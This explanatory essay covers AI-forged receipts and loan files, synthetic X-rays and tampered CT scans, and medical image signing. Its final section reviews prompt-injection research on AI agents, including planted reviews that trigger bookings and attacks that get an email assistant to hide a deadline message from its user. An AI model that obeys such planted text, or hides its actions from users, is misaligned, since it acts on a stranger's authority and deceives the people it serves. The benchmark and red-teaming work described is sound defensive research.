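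### Loan files, identity documents and damage photographs

People who check receipts for a living disagree about how convincing the fakes are. PYMNTS quotes an SAP Concur executive who tells customers not to trust their eyes. Ian Pay, ICAEW's head of data analytics, has yet to see an AI-generated receipt that would fool him, although he would not have noticed any that did.

Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?*, tested this with loan applications. They started with 47 genuine bank statements, payslips, tax forms and similar files belonging to one of the researchers. AI coding agents made 134 forged files for three fictitious applicants by replacing the name, address and identifying numbers while keeping the amounts, dates and balances. Three freelancers with experience of reviewing loans each received one applicant's files, without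 being told that any were forged.

The reviewers returned 132 judgements and marked 115 of the files as clear. They mentioned something the editing had changed in only 14 judgements (10.6%), and all 14 concerned identifying numbers that didn't agree. Reviewers also complained of cropped transactions and uneven backgrounds in some savings statements, but the genuine statements had the same flaws. The table groups the judgements by the contradictions in the files.

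| Contradictory identifiers | Judgements | Judgements that noted one |
|---|---|---|
| Within the file | 23 | 9 (39%) |
| Only between files | 78 | 5 (6%) |
| None found | 31 | 0 |

Software that reads account numbers correctly can easily compare them across 45 documents, a tedious task for someone earning $25 or $30 for the whole job. There was a contradiction to find for 101 of the 132 judgements, so accurate extraction could in principle have flagged about three-quarters of them, and better reading would make forgery easier to detect here. The real figure would probably be lower, because Ren and colleagues knowingly left these inconsistencies in and had the originals to compare. The test also included no genuine files, so it can't show how often honest applicants' papers contain similar mismatches. It was very small and came from Scam.ai, a company that sells detection.

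Forged statements like these keep the issuer's real fonts and layout. Payslips also lack forensic features such as holograms, which the image generators in Vinogradov's tests failed to reproduce on passports and identity cards.

Software can look for subtler traces than people can, with mixed results. The general-purpose models that Zhang and colleagues tested missed many AI-generated text images. The specialised detector in *Venus-DeFakerOne* (2026) does much better on some images, with a reported 95.77% accuracy on pictures from GPT-Image-2, a recent OpenAI generator whose cleaner textures make older detectors less reliable. The detector's average score on altered documents was 78.7, against 67.4 for DTD, a specialist document detector, but DTD scored higher on altered receipts, with 92.1 against 81.7. No detector here is good enough to decide a claim alone, and Verma of AppZen similarly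 says in the company's *AI-generated fake receipts* that there is no single, foolproof method. Still, PYMNTS goes too far in claiming that an AI-generated receipt leaves nothing to detect in the image.

A customer's photograph of a dented car is harder for an insurer to check than a receipt, because it has no total to add up or account number to compare. *Can You Trust What You See?* comes close to this case, although it concerns legal evidence. It matches each authentic photograph with synthetic versions of similar content from six image generators. This makes the test fair, because a detector can't succeed by learning that fakes show unusual subjects. The paper doesn't measure how many fabricated photographs insurers receive. Figures from insurers' fraud teams would have the same limit as AppZen's, since they would cover only the cases investigators had recognised. Even a perfect detector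 wouldn't catch a genuine photograph of someone else's car, or of damage from before the policy began. Inspecting the vehicle would settle more of these questions than the photograph can.

### Getting the record from its source

A company can obtain a record that the employee never handled instead of judging the receipt. If the employee paid with a company card, the card provider supplies the merchant, amount and time of the payment. ICAEW reports that some businesses are also piloting digital receipts that merchants send straight to the employer's system. Similarly, a supplier's accounting system can send a structured electronic invoice, which contains the amounts as labelled data. The buyer's software then has no picture to interpret, so its reading accuracy hardly matters.

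| Method | What it can establish | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Forgery detection | The image has traces of editing or generation | Fakes with few traces, and false claims with genuine receipts |
| Card matching | This card paid this merchant this amount at this time | Cash, personal cards, the items bought and the reason for buying them |
| Receipt sent by the merchant | The merchant recorded these items and this total | Merchants outside the scheme, and those who collude with the employee |
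| Structured electronic invoice sent over an authenticated connection | The supplier's system issued these data | Hijacked supplier systems, invented suppliers and undelivered goods |

Card matching could address some of the Emburse categories. An invented purchase has no matching payment, and an inflated total doesn't agree with the amount charged. An employee who loses a real receipt may be able to rely on the card record, and so has less reason to fabricate a replacement. But 27% of the American respondents said they had passed off personal purchases as business expenses because of their finances. Someone who buys a family dinner on a company card has a genuine receipt and a matching payment. Only the stated purpose is false, and a manager has to judge that from a diary or a conversation with the employee.

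Card matching also works poorly when employees pay with their own money. The company has no direct access to the payment record, and someone could have edited an uploaded bank statement too. Reviewing all such claims by hand would delay reimbursement for honest employees. Among the Americans who admitted passing off personal purchases as business expenses, 51% had paid fees or interest while waiting for reimbursement, so slower payment could add to one of the pressures behind false claims.

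Random audits are a compromise. Thrift suggests checking perhaps 10% of the claims below the approval limit. If each claim has an independent 10% chance of an audit, the probability that at least one of n fakes gets audited is

1 − 0.9ⁿ

If 10% of receipts are audited at random, an employee who submits two fakes, the average in AppZen's data, has a 19% chance of having at least one selected. For one worker at a European optical retailer who submitted 45, the chance would have been about 99%. The audit still has to include a better check than looking at the picture again, such as calling the restaurant or getting a payment record from the bank.

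Invoices involve larger sums, and they can be fraudulent even when they come from the genuine sender. ICAEW's *How to spot a fake AI-generated invoice* (2026) describes an Australian construction firm that paid AU$900,000 to criminals in 2024. The invoice came from the supplier's real email address, but someone had broken into the supplier's system and changed the bank details. The firm's bank later recovered most of the money. A structured invoice from that system could have carried the same false account number, and so could one with a valid digital signature if the intruder controlled the signing process. Journal of Accountancy's *A guide to fighting AI-fueled AP/AR fraud* warns that a language model can supply a long paper trail for a "ghost vendor" that does no real business. Once a company has accepted such a vendor, the vendor's invoices do come from the registered sender. The buyer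 can catch the first fraud by confirming any change of bank details through a phone number it already holds, and the second by having someone outside the purchasing team confirm that the goods arrived.

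## Synthetic X-rays and altered scans

In a study published in *Radiology* in March 2026, Mickael Tordjman of Mount Sinai in New York and his colleagues found that radiologists diagnosed fabricated X-rays about as accurately as real ones but were much worse at telling which were fabricated. An insurer that relies on a fabricated X-ray could pay for a fracture that doesn't exist.

### Seventeen radiologists, three phases

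Neuroscience News' *AI-Generated Medical Images Deceive Even Top Radiologists* reprints the study's abstract. The readers were 17 radiologists from six countries, ranging from trainees to people with up to 40 years' experience. They worked through three phases between April and August 2025:

1. Without knowing the study's purpose, they rated the quality of 154 X-rays of chests, spines and limbs and gave a diagnosis for each. Half were real, and OpenAI's GPT-4o had generated the other 77. The researchers also asked whether the readers had noticed anything unusual.
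2. After learning that some images were synthetic, they sorted the X-rays into real and AI-generated.
3. They did the same with 110 chest X-rays, half of them from RoentGen, a Stanford model built to generate chest X-rays.

In the first phase, seven of the 17 readers (41%) reported AI-generated images without prompting. The 41% is the share of readers who became suspicious, not the share of fakes they caught, and one clumsy fake could have been enough to alert a reader. Blum writes in *AI-generated X-rays stump radiologists* that 76% of the readers hadn't known that tools like ChatGPT could make realistic X-rays, so most had little reason to look for them.

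Once they knew, they averaged 75% on the first set and 70% on the second, where guessing would score 50%. The difference between the sets could be due to chance. Individual scores on the first set ranged from 58% to 92%. RSNA's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), the press release from the journal's publisher, says individual scores on the second set ranged from 62% to 78%. The abstract reports that range as the confidence interval for the average, so the press release probably mislabels it.

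Hall (2026), in *Can Radiologists Identify Fake Radiographs Created with AI?*, reports how four AI models did on the same sorting task. On the first set, GPT-4o scored 85.1%, GPT-5 82.5%, Llama 4 Maverick 59.1% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 56.5%. GPT-4o had made the fakes in that set, which may have helped it recognise them. On RoentGen's images its score fell to 75.5%, while the best of the other models reached 89%. A high score on one generator's images is therefore weak evidence that a model will catch another's. All four models are now old, and none caught every fake.

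### Correct diagnoses of patients who don't exist

The diagnoses from the first phase matter more for accuracy. JUCM's *Deepfake X-Rays Could Be Hard To Spot* reports that about 92% of them were correct, for fake and real images alike. A synthetic X-ray does not come from a patient, so "correct" presumably means the reader reported the condition the image was meant to show. That would put r in the payoff formula at about 0.92.

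Diagnosing the images therefore gave readers no hint that some were fake. If the fakes had been harder to interpret, readers might have become suspicious. Blum reports that in the second phase, too, readers were as confident about fake images as about real ones.

*Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a 2026 review, cites a test of a much weaker reader, GPT-4V. Without clinical context, its first diagnosis was right for only 8.3% of 206 real images, and it often described findings that weren't there. A forger could hardly rely on GPT-4V to report a fake pneumonia. The gap between 8% and 92% leaves plenty of room for better reading to make forgery more effective, though less than those figures suggest if the forger picks an obvious condition.

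Skill at reading X-rays may also help expose fakes. Years of experience made no difference to how well the 17 radiologists spotted them, but specialists in bones, joints and muscles did significantly better than the rest. Tordjman says the synthetic fractures often looked too clean and appeared on only one side of the bone. Someone who knows how bones break is more likely to find that odd.

### How many fakes would a radiologist catch at work?

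Half the images in each set were fake, and after the first phase the readers knew to look for them. Hall quotes Tordjman as saying that one in five AI-generated X-rays escaped detection. If that figure is for the first set, the readers caught 80% of the fakes. Since their overall accuracy was 75%, they must also have called about 30% of the real X-rays fake, which is too many for a clinic to work with.

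Fake X-rays from newer image generators seem harder to catch at first sight. In *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed four radiologists 320 real chest X-rays and 1,280 fakes from two models, GPT-Image-2 and a Gemini 3 image model. The radiologists caught 45% of the fakes and mistook 7.6% of the real images for fakes.

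The fall from 80% to 45% looks like a large improvement in the fakes, but the second group was also much slower to accuse a real image. A standard measure separates the two effects:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of fakes caught, F is the share of real images called fake, and z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. The result is about 1.4 for Tordjman's first set and 1.3 for Wang's study. On this rough estimate, which depends on the "one in five" figure, the two groups could tell real images from fakes about equally well and differed mainly in how readily they called an image fake.

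Comparisons within Wang's study are safer, because the same people judged all the images. They caught 56% of the fakes that a model had produced from a written description alone, but only 34% of those it had produced from a description and a real X-ray of a healthy person. Wang and colleagues warn that someone could give a model their own normal X-ray and use the resulting fake to support a false claim.

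The radiologists did better when they saw a fake they had missed next to a real X-ray of the same disease. They picked out the fake in 79% of pairs for the GPT model and 84% for the Gemini model. But they knew that one image in each pair was fake, so guessing would have scored 50%. In ordinary work, radiologists rarely have a matched real image for comparison.

Fakes made up 80% of the images in this study, a far higher share than would occur in any hospital. If one X-ray in 1,000 were fake and radiologists performed as they did here, only about one in 170 of the images they flagged as fake would actually be fake.

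Detection rates also vary widely between images. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists can identify three out of four AI-generated images* describes a test in which 182 radiologists judged 10 real and 20 synthetic images. Only 24% recognised the most convincing fake, a head CT. A forger can discard all but the best image, so the average detection rate probably overstates the chance of catching a careful forger. The eight most convincing fakes were all CT or MRI images, which suggests that ordinary X-rays are not the hardest fakes to detect.

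### Altered CT scans in 2019

Forged medical images could mislead radiologists before chatbots could generate images. In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) altered small regions of real three-dimensional chest scans, adding signs of lung cancer to some and removing them from others. Three radiologists, unaware of the tampering, then diagnosed 80 scans, as did an AI model that had won a $1 million lung cancer competition in 2017.

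| Reader | Real cancers found, of 10 | Healthy patients cleared, of 10 | Added cancers diagnosed as cancer, of 30 | Patients judged healthy after removal, of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist, 2 years' experience | 9 | 10 | 29 | 28 |
| Radiologist, 5 years | 10 | 10 | 30 | 27 |
| Radiologist, 7 years | 10 | 10 | 30 | 26 |
| AI model | 10 | 10 | 30 | 26 |

These counts come from the paper's results table. According to the paper's text, the model misdiagnosed every patient whose scan had been tampered with, but the table shows that it still reported cancer in four patients whose tumours the researchers had removed from the scans.

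The radiologists thought that a third of the fake cancers needed immediate surgery or a biopsy. More experienced radiologists also rated the fake cancers as more malignant. With only three radiologists, this could easily be chance, but it is what one would expect if experts drew firmer conclusions from the same false evidence.

Warning the radiologists about the tampering helped a little. In a second trial of 20 scans, they still misdiagnosed 60% or 70% of the patients with added cancers (the paper gives both figures) and about 90% of those with removed cancers. One radiologist learned to recognise a pattern that exposed several fakes. The same radiologist identified all ten fakes in a cruder set, in which software had pasted in tumours from other scans, but also called three of ten real cancers fake.

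Mirsky and colleagues describe their method as, among other things, an adversarial attack on the AI model. But the radiologists reached nearly the same conclusions as the model, so the scans did show what the researchers wanted them to show. They were therefore fabricated inputs rather than images that only a machine misreads. Research that AuntMinnie reported in 2021 found the same weakness in breast imaging, where more than two-thirds of a set of tampered images fooled an AI model.

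### Is a more accurate diagnostic model easier to deceive?

Neither study compared diagnostic models of differing accuracy on the same forgeries. Mirsky's team tested only one model, and Tordjman's team used its four models to detect fakes, not to diagnose patients. Mirsky's four readers saw the same scans, but all of them made too few errors on genuine ones for their results to show whether accuracy matters.

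There is a theoretical reason to expect that it does. Suppose that a model reports cancer in a share s of the scans that show it and a share f of those that don't, and that it treats altered scans like real ones. Adding a tumour then raises the chance of a cancer report from f to s, and removing one lowers it from s to f. Either way, tampering changes that chance by

s − f

With a poor model, where s is 60% and f is 20%, a forgery changes the chance of a positive diagnosis by 40 percentage points. With an accurate model, where s is 95% and f is 5%, the same forgery changes it by 90 points, making it more than twice as effective. If a model diagnosed at random, s would equal f and the forgery would have no effect.

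The objection about clean, typed receipts also applies to added tumours, since a forger can add one large enough for even the poor model to find. It applies less to removal, because the forger has to start from the patient's real tumour, which a poor model might have missed anyway. Removed tumours would therefore be the better test of whether accuracy by itself raises the reward for tampering. The calculation also assumes that a better model doesn't notice the alteration, which researchers would have to check for each model.

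Reliance on scans and on the AI that reads them could matter more than either effect. Mirsky and colleagues point out that doctors sometimes treat a patient based on a scan, without further tests. JUCM mentions that the head of New York City's public hospitals is ready to replace radiologists with AI for some uses. That would remove one chance to catch a forged image, though the detection rates above suggest it isn't a very good one. The larger loss might be that no radiologist would call the doctor who examined the patient when a scan is puzzling.

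### Who would gain from a false scan

Fake medical scans could serve many aims, which require very different kinds of access. Hall quotes Tordjman on their possible use in insurance claims, lawsuits and Munchausen syndrome, in which people feign illness to get medical attention. Wang and colleagues add disability and fitness-for-work certificates. Dataconomy reports that Elisabeth Bik, a specialist in the integrity of scientific images, pointed out the risk to research. Mirsky and colleagues list further motives, including ransom, murder, sabotaging a rival's research and driving a politician from office.

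| Aim | Whose scan | Access the forger needs |
|---|---|---|
| A payout, a legal settlement, a certificate or medical attention | The forger's own | A way to hand in an image |
| False research results | Real or invented study participants | Control over the study's data |
| Harm to a patient, a rival or a hospital, or a ransom | Someone else's | A way into the hospital's systems |

Image generators have reduced effort most in the first row. Mirsky's team had to train a specialised network, whereas a claimant can now use a chatbot. Sabotage still requires someone to get into a hospital's network, which may not be very hard. In a penetration test at a working hospital, Mirsky's team intercepted and altered CT scans. In *A Hidden Vulnerability in Healthcare*, Huq and Alves found 3,627 medical imaging servers that anyone could reach from the public internet in late 2025. Only five used the port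 reserved for encrypted connections.

These findings show that fake medical images could be misused, but the evidence that people are misusing them is much weaker than for fake receipts, where AppZen could at least count the ones it caught. Wang and colleagues state that they did not study fraudulent use, and Tordjman, as Blum quotes him, describes hackers planting fake medical data as something that may happen in the future. An X-ray alone may not be enough for a fraudulent claim, because a real broken leg usually also leaves records of an emergency visit, a cast and follow-up appointments, and an insurer can ask for all of them.

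### Signatures on stored scans

Scanners, archives and viewing stations exchange images in a standard format called DICOM (Digital Imaging and Communications in Medicine), which can include a digital signature. NEMA's *DICOM PS3.15 2024c* (2024), the standard's security part, describes a signature by the device that creates the image. Any later system can use it to check that the pixels are unaltered, but the standard doesn't require the device to sign. NEMA's *DICOM PS3.15 2026c* (2026) also describes signatures by a technician or physician, whom the system identifies through a login or smart card.

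Mirsky and colleagues think the best way to detect their attack is to have the scanner sign each image. The scanner has to do this before anyone can intercept the image. If the archive signed scans on arrival instead, it would put a valid signature on any scan altered on the way, much as a passport office signs a morphed photo. The viewing software also has to check the signature. NEMA's *DICOM PS3.15 2022a* (2022) expects systems that claim to support signatures to check them "wherever possible".

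Hospitals seem to have made little use of these security features. In 2019 Mirsky and colleagues wrote that they had never seen a signature in use, though some makers of archive software offered them. One supplier with more than 2,000 installations told them that its hospitals didn't encrypt images on their internal networks because doing so was "not common practice". Desjardins, who has written about DICOM's security, told Diagnostic Imaging that most of the security features couldn't be used because manufacturers hadn't built them in.

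A specialist interviewed for Healthcare Innovation's *Imaging Systems Vulnerable to Cyberattack* gives two reasons. Manufacturers believed that images were safe where they were, and managing the keys and certificates takes a lot of work. *Cybersecurity Challenges for PACS and Medical Imaging* similarly describes many protections as not in common use. These accounts are several years old, and some hospitals may have changed their practice since, but in March 2026 Tordjman's team was still recommending that images be signed at capture. Huq and Alves's count suggests that many operators neglect simpler protections too, although it covers only exposed servers and measures encryption, not signing.

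### Scans that patients bring in

Suppose a hospital signs every scan and its viewing software checks the signatures. Anyone who alters a stored scan without the keys will now trigger a warning. Then a patient brings in a disc from a clinic abroad, with an unsigned scan that shows a spinal fracture.

The hospital can infer almost nothing from the missing signature, because signing is optional and apparently rare, so most honest patients would also bring unsigned files. Desjardins recommends that receiving systems warn users when a signature is missing or can't be verified. Until most scanners sign their images, that warning would appear for nearly every outside scan, and staff would learn to ignore it.

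A signed file would help only if the hospital knew whose signature to trust. Under the 2026 standard, each site decides how to issue, authenticate and distribute the certificates that link a key to its owner. A hospital can easily recognise its own scanners' keys, but it may have no way to confirm that an unfamiliar key belongs to a clinic abroad. A forger could create a key and sign a fake with it, and the signature would be mathematically valid. *DICOM Structured Reporting and Cancer Clinical Trials Results* reported in 2007 that recipients had no widely shared system for validating signatures from elsewhere. According to *Cybersecurity in PACS and Medical Imaging*, DICOM has had a secure file type since 2001, intended mainly for discs and similar media, that can include a signature, so the format itself is not the obstacle.

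Insurers and courts are in an even weaker position if they accept an ordinary picture file or a printout. Converting or printing a DICOM image removes its DICOM signature, so a genuine X-ray comes with no more proof of authenticity than a fabricated one.

Tordjman's team also suggests invisible watermarks. Blum explains that these could mark an image as made by ChatGPT or name the hospital or technician that took a real one. The first kind depends on every image generator cooperating. The second would stay with the picture, but Mirsky and colleagues found no medical device that used one, possibly because watermarks add noise that could interfere with a diagnosis.

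For now, an organisation relying on a scan can ask the clinic that took it to send it directly, using contact details found independently. The clinic will have no original of a fabricated X-ray, and if a patient has altered a real one, the clinic's copy will differ. If the clinic has closed or doesn't answer, and the decision is important enough, a hospital can scan the patient again, though this costs money and, for an X-ray or CT scan, adds a dose of radiation. A new scan can check for a tumour or a recent fracture, but it may not settle a claim about an injury that has since healed.

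## Planted instructions on pages that AI agents read

A fabricated X-ray can mislead a doctor or an insurer, who then decides what to do, but an AI agent can act on what it reads without waiting for anyone. An agent is a language model with tools, such as a browser, an email account or a connection to a bank, and it chooses which tool to use next as it works through a user's task. Anyone who can write text that the agent will read may be able to influence that choice. An attacker can try this by putting malicious instructions into data that the agent may take in, which NIST calls agent hijacking, or indirect prompt injection.

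Several studies from 2023 and 2024 found that more capable models were easier to hijack. Two large tests in 2026 found no such relationship, although every model tested was vulnerable.

### One text for the request and the page

When a user asks an assistant to summarise a web page, the application fetches the page and pastes it into a longer text together with the request. Yi, Kiciman and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models*, write this step as

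P = Combine(T, C, f(I))

where I is the user's instruction, f(I) the application's own wording of it, C the outside content, and T a template that holds the two together. P is the single text that the model receives.

A conventional program keeps its commands in its code and treats the page as data, so a sentence on the page can't normally become a command. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *AgentDojo* that language models work directly on text and have no formal way to tell instructions from data. A developer can put markers around the page and tell the model to ignore any instructions between them. But the markers are also text, so they work only to the extent that the model has been trained to follow them.

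In *INJECAGENT*, Zhan, Liang and colleagues (2024) give the example of a user who asks an agent whether a dentist has good reviews on a health site. One of the reviews the agent fetches is an attacker's request to book an appointment. The agent has a booking tool, and the request resembles those that users make every day. The attack succeeds if the agent books the appointment.

Proof of authenticity wouldn't have prevented this, because the review did come from the health site and the account it appeared to come from. The agent's mistake was to treat a stranger's text as if it had the user's authority. Agents can't ignore all outside text, because users often want them to act on it. One task in AgentDojo is to pay a bill stored in a file, so the agent has to take the recipient and the amount from that file.

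### Early evidence that abler models were easier to exploit

The Inverse Scaling Prize was a contest to find tasks on which larger language models do worse. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a winning entry with 1,000 examples. The model had to repeat or capitalise sentences without following any instructions in them, and the last sentence contained a command. The smallest models did badly because they couldn't copy the text. Performance improved with scale until training took about 10²¹ arithmetic operations, then got worse in every series of models.

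McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the larger models followed the planted instruction because they had become better at following instructions. The worst scores among large models came from two series that developers had trained further on human ratings. The contest scored models on the probability they gave to the correct text, so part of the decline may reflect greater confidence in wrong answers.

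BIPIA, a benchmark by Yi and colleagues that first appeared in 2023, plants instructions in emails, news articles, tables and answers to programming questions. They tested 25 models and compared the results with each model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where members of the public compare models' answers. Higher-rated models tended to follow the planted instructions more often on text tasks (a correlation of 0.66), but not on code tasks (−0.03). GPT-4, the top-rated model, followed 31% of the planted instructions across all tasks, against an average of 12%.

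OpenAI's two models, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, account for much of the pattern. Without them, the correlation across all tasks, recalculated from the published results, falls from 0.64 to 0.40. WizardLM-70B had the third-highest rating but followed only 8% of the instructions. On the code tasks, Yi and colleagues saw GPT-4 recognise that some programs were harmful and refuse to pass them on, so a better understanding of the text sometimes helped the model resist.

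Sun and Miceli-Barone (2024), in *Scaling Behavior of Machine Translation with Large Language Models under Prompt Injection*, asked models to translate questions, each with an added instruction to answer it instead. When OpenAI's older models translated from English into German or French, performance peaked at a middle size and then fell sharply. Two GPT-3.5 models reversed the trend, though they were as large as the biggest of the older ones. Llama 2 got worse with size when the prompt included no example translation, but generally not when it included one. How a model was trained and prompted evidently mattered more than its size. The study used a crude scoring method, which counted an output as a translation if it ended in a question mark.

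Models also did worse when the source text was in English, the language they know best. Sun and Miceli-Barone think that English questions distract them more, which could directly link better reading to easier exploitation. However, adding the planted instruction lowered the average score by about the same amount in both directions, 27.5 points from German into English and 24.5 points from English into German.

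AgentDojo tests AI agents that use tools in simulated email, chat, travel and banking services. Debenedetti and colleagues combined 97 user tasks with attackers' goals to make 629 test cases, and used software to check whether each attack had achieved its goal, for instance whether money had moved. Across ten models, the more capable ones tended to be easier to attack. The researchers called this potentially unsurprising, because weak models often failed to carry out the attacker's task even when the injection had succeeded.

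### Weak models fail the attacker too

For text in images, the chance r that a planted instruction works was the product of p, the chance that the model reads it, and q, the chance that it acts on it. For an agent, it helps to split q in two:

r = p u k

where u is the chance that the model takes the text as a command and k the chance that it then completes the attacker's task. A model that improves at every task has a higher k. Its attack success rate can therefore rise even if it has become no more gullible.

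For InjecAgent, Zhan and colleagues tested 30 agents on 1,054 cases. Many of the agents produced output that was malformed or had no useful content, so the researchers calculated the attack success rate both among usable outputs and among all outputs. The table gives percentages, and the usable share for Qwen-7B is calculated from the other two columns.

| Agent | Usable outputs | Attack success, usable outputs | Attack success, all outputs |
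|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | about 24 | 87.4 | 21.1 |
| Llama2-70B | 45.1 | 86.9 | 39.2 |
| GPT-4, prompted to use tools | 98.8 | 23.6 | 23.3 |
| GPT-4, trained to use tools | 99.9 | 6.6 | 6.6 |

Qwen-7B looks slightly safer than the prompted GPT-4 when all outputs are counted, but it is almost four times as vulnerable when only usable outputs are counted. Its 87.4% is based on only a quarter of the cases, which may not be typical, but the gap is too wide to dismiss. The two GPT-4 rows also differ by a factor of more than three, and the main difference between them is how OpenAI had prepared the model to use tools.

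A clumsy model is safer in one sense, since an account holder may not care why a fraudulent transfer failed. But it would also fail at the account holder's own tasks. Among agents good enough to be worth using, k is high and most of the difference in risk comes from u.

AgentDojo includes a way to estimate k. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that AgentDojo can also run each attacker's task alone, as if the user had asked for it. If a model completes 40% of these tasks for a user and 20% when the instruction is planted in an email, it has taken roughly half of the planted instructions as commands. Even GPT-4o, one of the strongest models in the original test, never completed one of the travel attacks, which required it to book an expensive hotel and also email out personal information, though it often did one of the two.

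Incompetence can't explain all the early results. In the Inverse Scaling task, medium-sized models could already copy the text and larger ones did worse, so u seems to have risen with scale for those models.

### Larger tests in 2026

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports the results of a public competition held by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security. In the competition, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models in 41 scenarios. In most scenarios, an attempt counted as a success only if the agent took a harmful action and its final answer gave no sign of it. In one, participants had to get an email assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. About 3% of attempts (8,648) succeeded.

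Attackers' success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its correlation with scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, was −0.31 (p = 0.3). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on those questions, but attackers succeeded against Kimi K2 only 4.8% of the time. Within the Claude family, the rate was lower for more capable models, at 1.3% for Haiku 4.5, 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.5.

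Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training recipe matter more than its capability. They didn't vary the training themselves, so they infer this from the variation that capability doesn't explain. The two versions of GPT-4 in InjecAgent and the GPT-3.5 translation results support the same conclusion. Several of the co-authors work for Anthropic, OpenAI or Meta, whose models were in the competition, but participants didn't know which model they were attacking.

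*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on longer jobs in a computer terminal, such as repairing software or organising files. The researchers planted 56 kinds of attack in files, program output and other material the agents would come across. On average, 19.6% of the attacks succeeded, with a range from 3.2% to 41.9%. The success rate had a correlation of −0.28 with scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning.

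The plot behind that correlation leaves out three models, including GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, two of the most capable. Nguyen and colleagues also measured how many jobs each of 18 models, including those three, completed when there was no attack. The correlation between this score and attack success works out to 0.07, which is close to zero.

Llama-3.2-3B completed only 17.5% of the ordinary jobs but carried out 29.9% of the attacks, so incompetence doesn't always protect a model, perhaps because some attacks need only a single command. Attacks succeeded 26.3% of the time against GPT-5, compared with 8.4% for the much smaller GPT-5-Nano and 12.6% for the newer GPT-5.4. GPT-5 often mistook the planted instruction for a legitimate step and carried it out along with the user's job. It finished that job in 94.3% of the runs under attack, so a user who checked only whether the work was done would usually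 have missed the attack.

With so few models, the correlations are imprecise. Approximate 95% intervals run from −0.74 to 0.29 for the competition and from −0.68 to 0.25 for INFUSE, and they would be wider if they accounted for similarities between models from the same family. The two tests therefore don't show that capability protects a model, but they are evidence against a correlation as high as BIPIA's 0.66.

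### Three success rates for one model

Participants in the competition succeeded in 0.5% of their attempts on Claude Opus 4.5. Dziemian and colleagues also reran 2,679 attacks that had each worked on at least one model, and 2.5% of them succeeded against Opus 4.5. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a 4.7% success rate for a single strong attack on a Gray Swan benchmark. The three rates come from different attacks on the same model. The 0.5% figure counts every participant's failed attempts, including those of beginners, while the rerun left out attacks that had never worked.

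The 19.6% average in INFUSE doesn't show that agents had become more vulnerable since the competition, because INFUSE tested several older and smaller models and didn't require the attack to stay hidden from the user. Attackers in the competition could see the conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, advantages that real attackers usually lack. Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound for attacks that get one turn with the agent.

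Measured attack success rates also depend on the scoring method. INFUSE used a language model to judge whether each attack had succeeded, and comparison with human judges showed that the model tended to miss some successful attacks. Attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest success rate, 3.2%, but only because a spending limit cut its runs short. Automatic checks for traces such as stolen files gave a rate of 11.4%.

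The software around the model also affects how often attacks succeed. Nguyen and colleagues took 456 combinations of model, job and attack that had succeeded with their simple terminal agent and repeated them in two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI. Only 22% succeeded again. Some of the drop would probably have occurred even with the same agent, because an attack that works once on a model doesn't always work again.

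Resistance can also depend on how the text arrives. *TRACER* (2026) tested versions of a model that had learned to resist planted instructions in follow-up messages. Attacks succeeded 18% of the time in those messages and 53% of the time when the same text came as retrieved documents. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) compared 13 models on AgentDojo with attacks in two places, and concluded that testing one place can miss failures in the other. A company choosing between two agents would need to test both with the kinds of content and the tools it plans to give them.

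### Results for newer models

Competitions alone can't show whether models are improving, because the models, scenarios and attackers all change. In an earlier challenge that Gray Swan (2025) ran with the UK's AI Security Institute, 62,000 of 1.8 million attempts on 22 models succeeded, or 3.4%. The rate in the later competition was close, at 3.2%, but that competition had different scenarios and also required concealment.

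Rerunning the same attacks on successive models is more informative. The collection that succeeded 45% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded only 16% of the time against Gemini 3 Pro. In June 2026 Anthropic said that Mythos 5 had the lowest attack success rate yet on an external Gray Swan benchmark. Anthropic also reported, based partly on a new benchmark, that Sonnet 5 resisted injection better than Sonnet 4.6. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on Anthropic's documentation for those models, says that robustness improved again. It also says that Mythos 5.1 showed a relative weakness in general behavioural tests because it tends to accept claims of authorisation that it can't verify.

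These improvements are probably real, but they may not carry over fully to unfamiliar attacks. After the competition, Gray Swan gave each participating developer the attacks on its own models for robustness research, so later models may have learned from similar attacks. *TRACER* measured a drop in protection between two formats, which shows how narrow such learning can be.

Tests by outsiders help, especially if they include new attacks. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a model that anyone can download, lists a Gray Swan injection test and a public bug bounty among the checks before release. Dziemian and colleagues plan to repeat their competition every quarter with new scenarios, because fixed sets of attacks soon go out of date.

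### Fewer successes per attempt, more attempts

An attack success rate is a risk per attempt. The total harm H also depends on how many planted instructions agents meet and how much each success costs:

H = N s G

where N is the number of encounters, s the success rate and G the average loss. The table uses invented numbers for two years in which the success rate falls to a tenth.

| | Year 1 | Year 2, same access | Year 2, wider access |
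|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with planted instructions | 1,000,000 | 20,000,000 | 20,000,000 |
| Success rate | 5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Successful attacks | 50,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Average loss | $20 | $20 | $100 |
| Total loss | $1 million | $2 million | $10 million |

The agents in the second year are ten times better at resisting each attack, but people use them so much more that losses double. If users also let them make larger payments, losses rise tenfold. Total harm falls only if the attacks' success rate drops faster than the number of encounters multiplied by the average loss grows.

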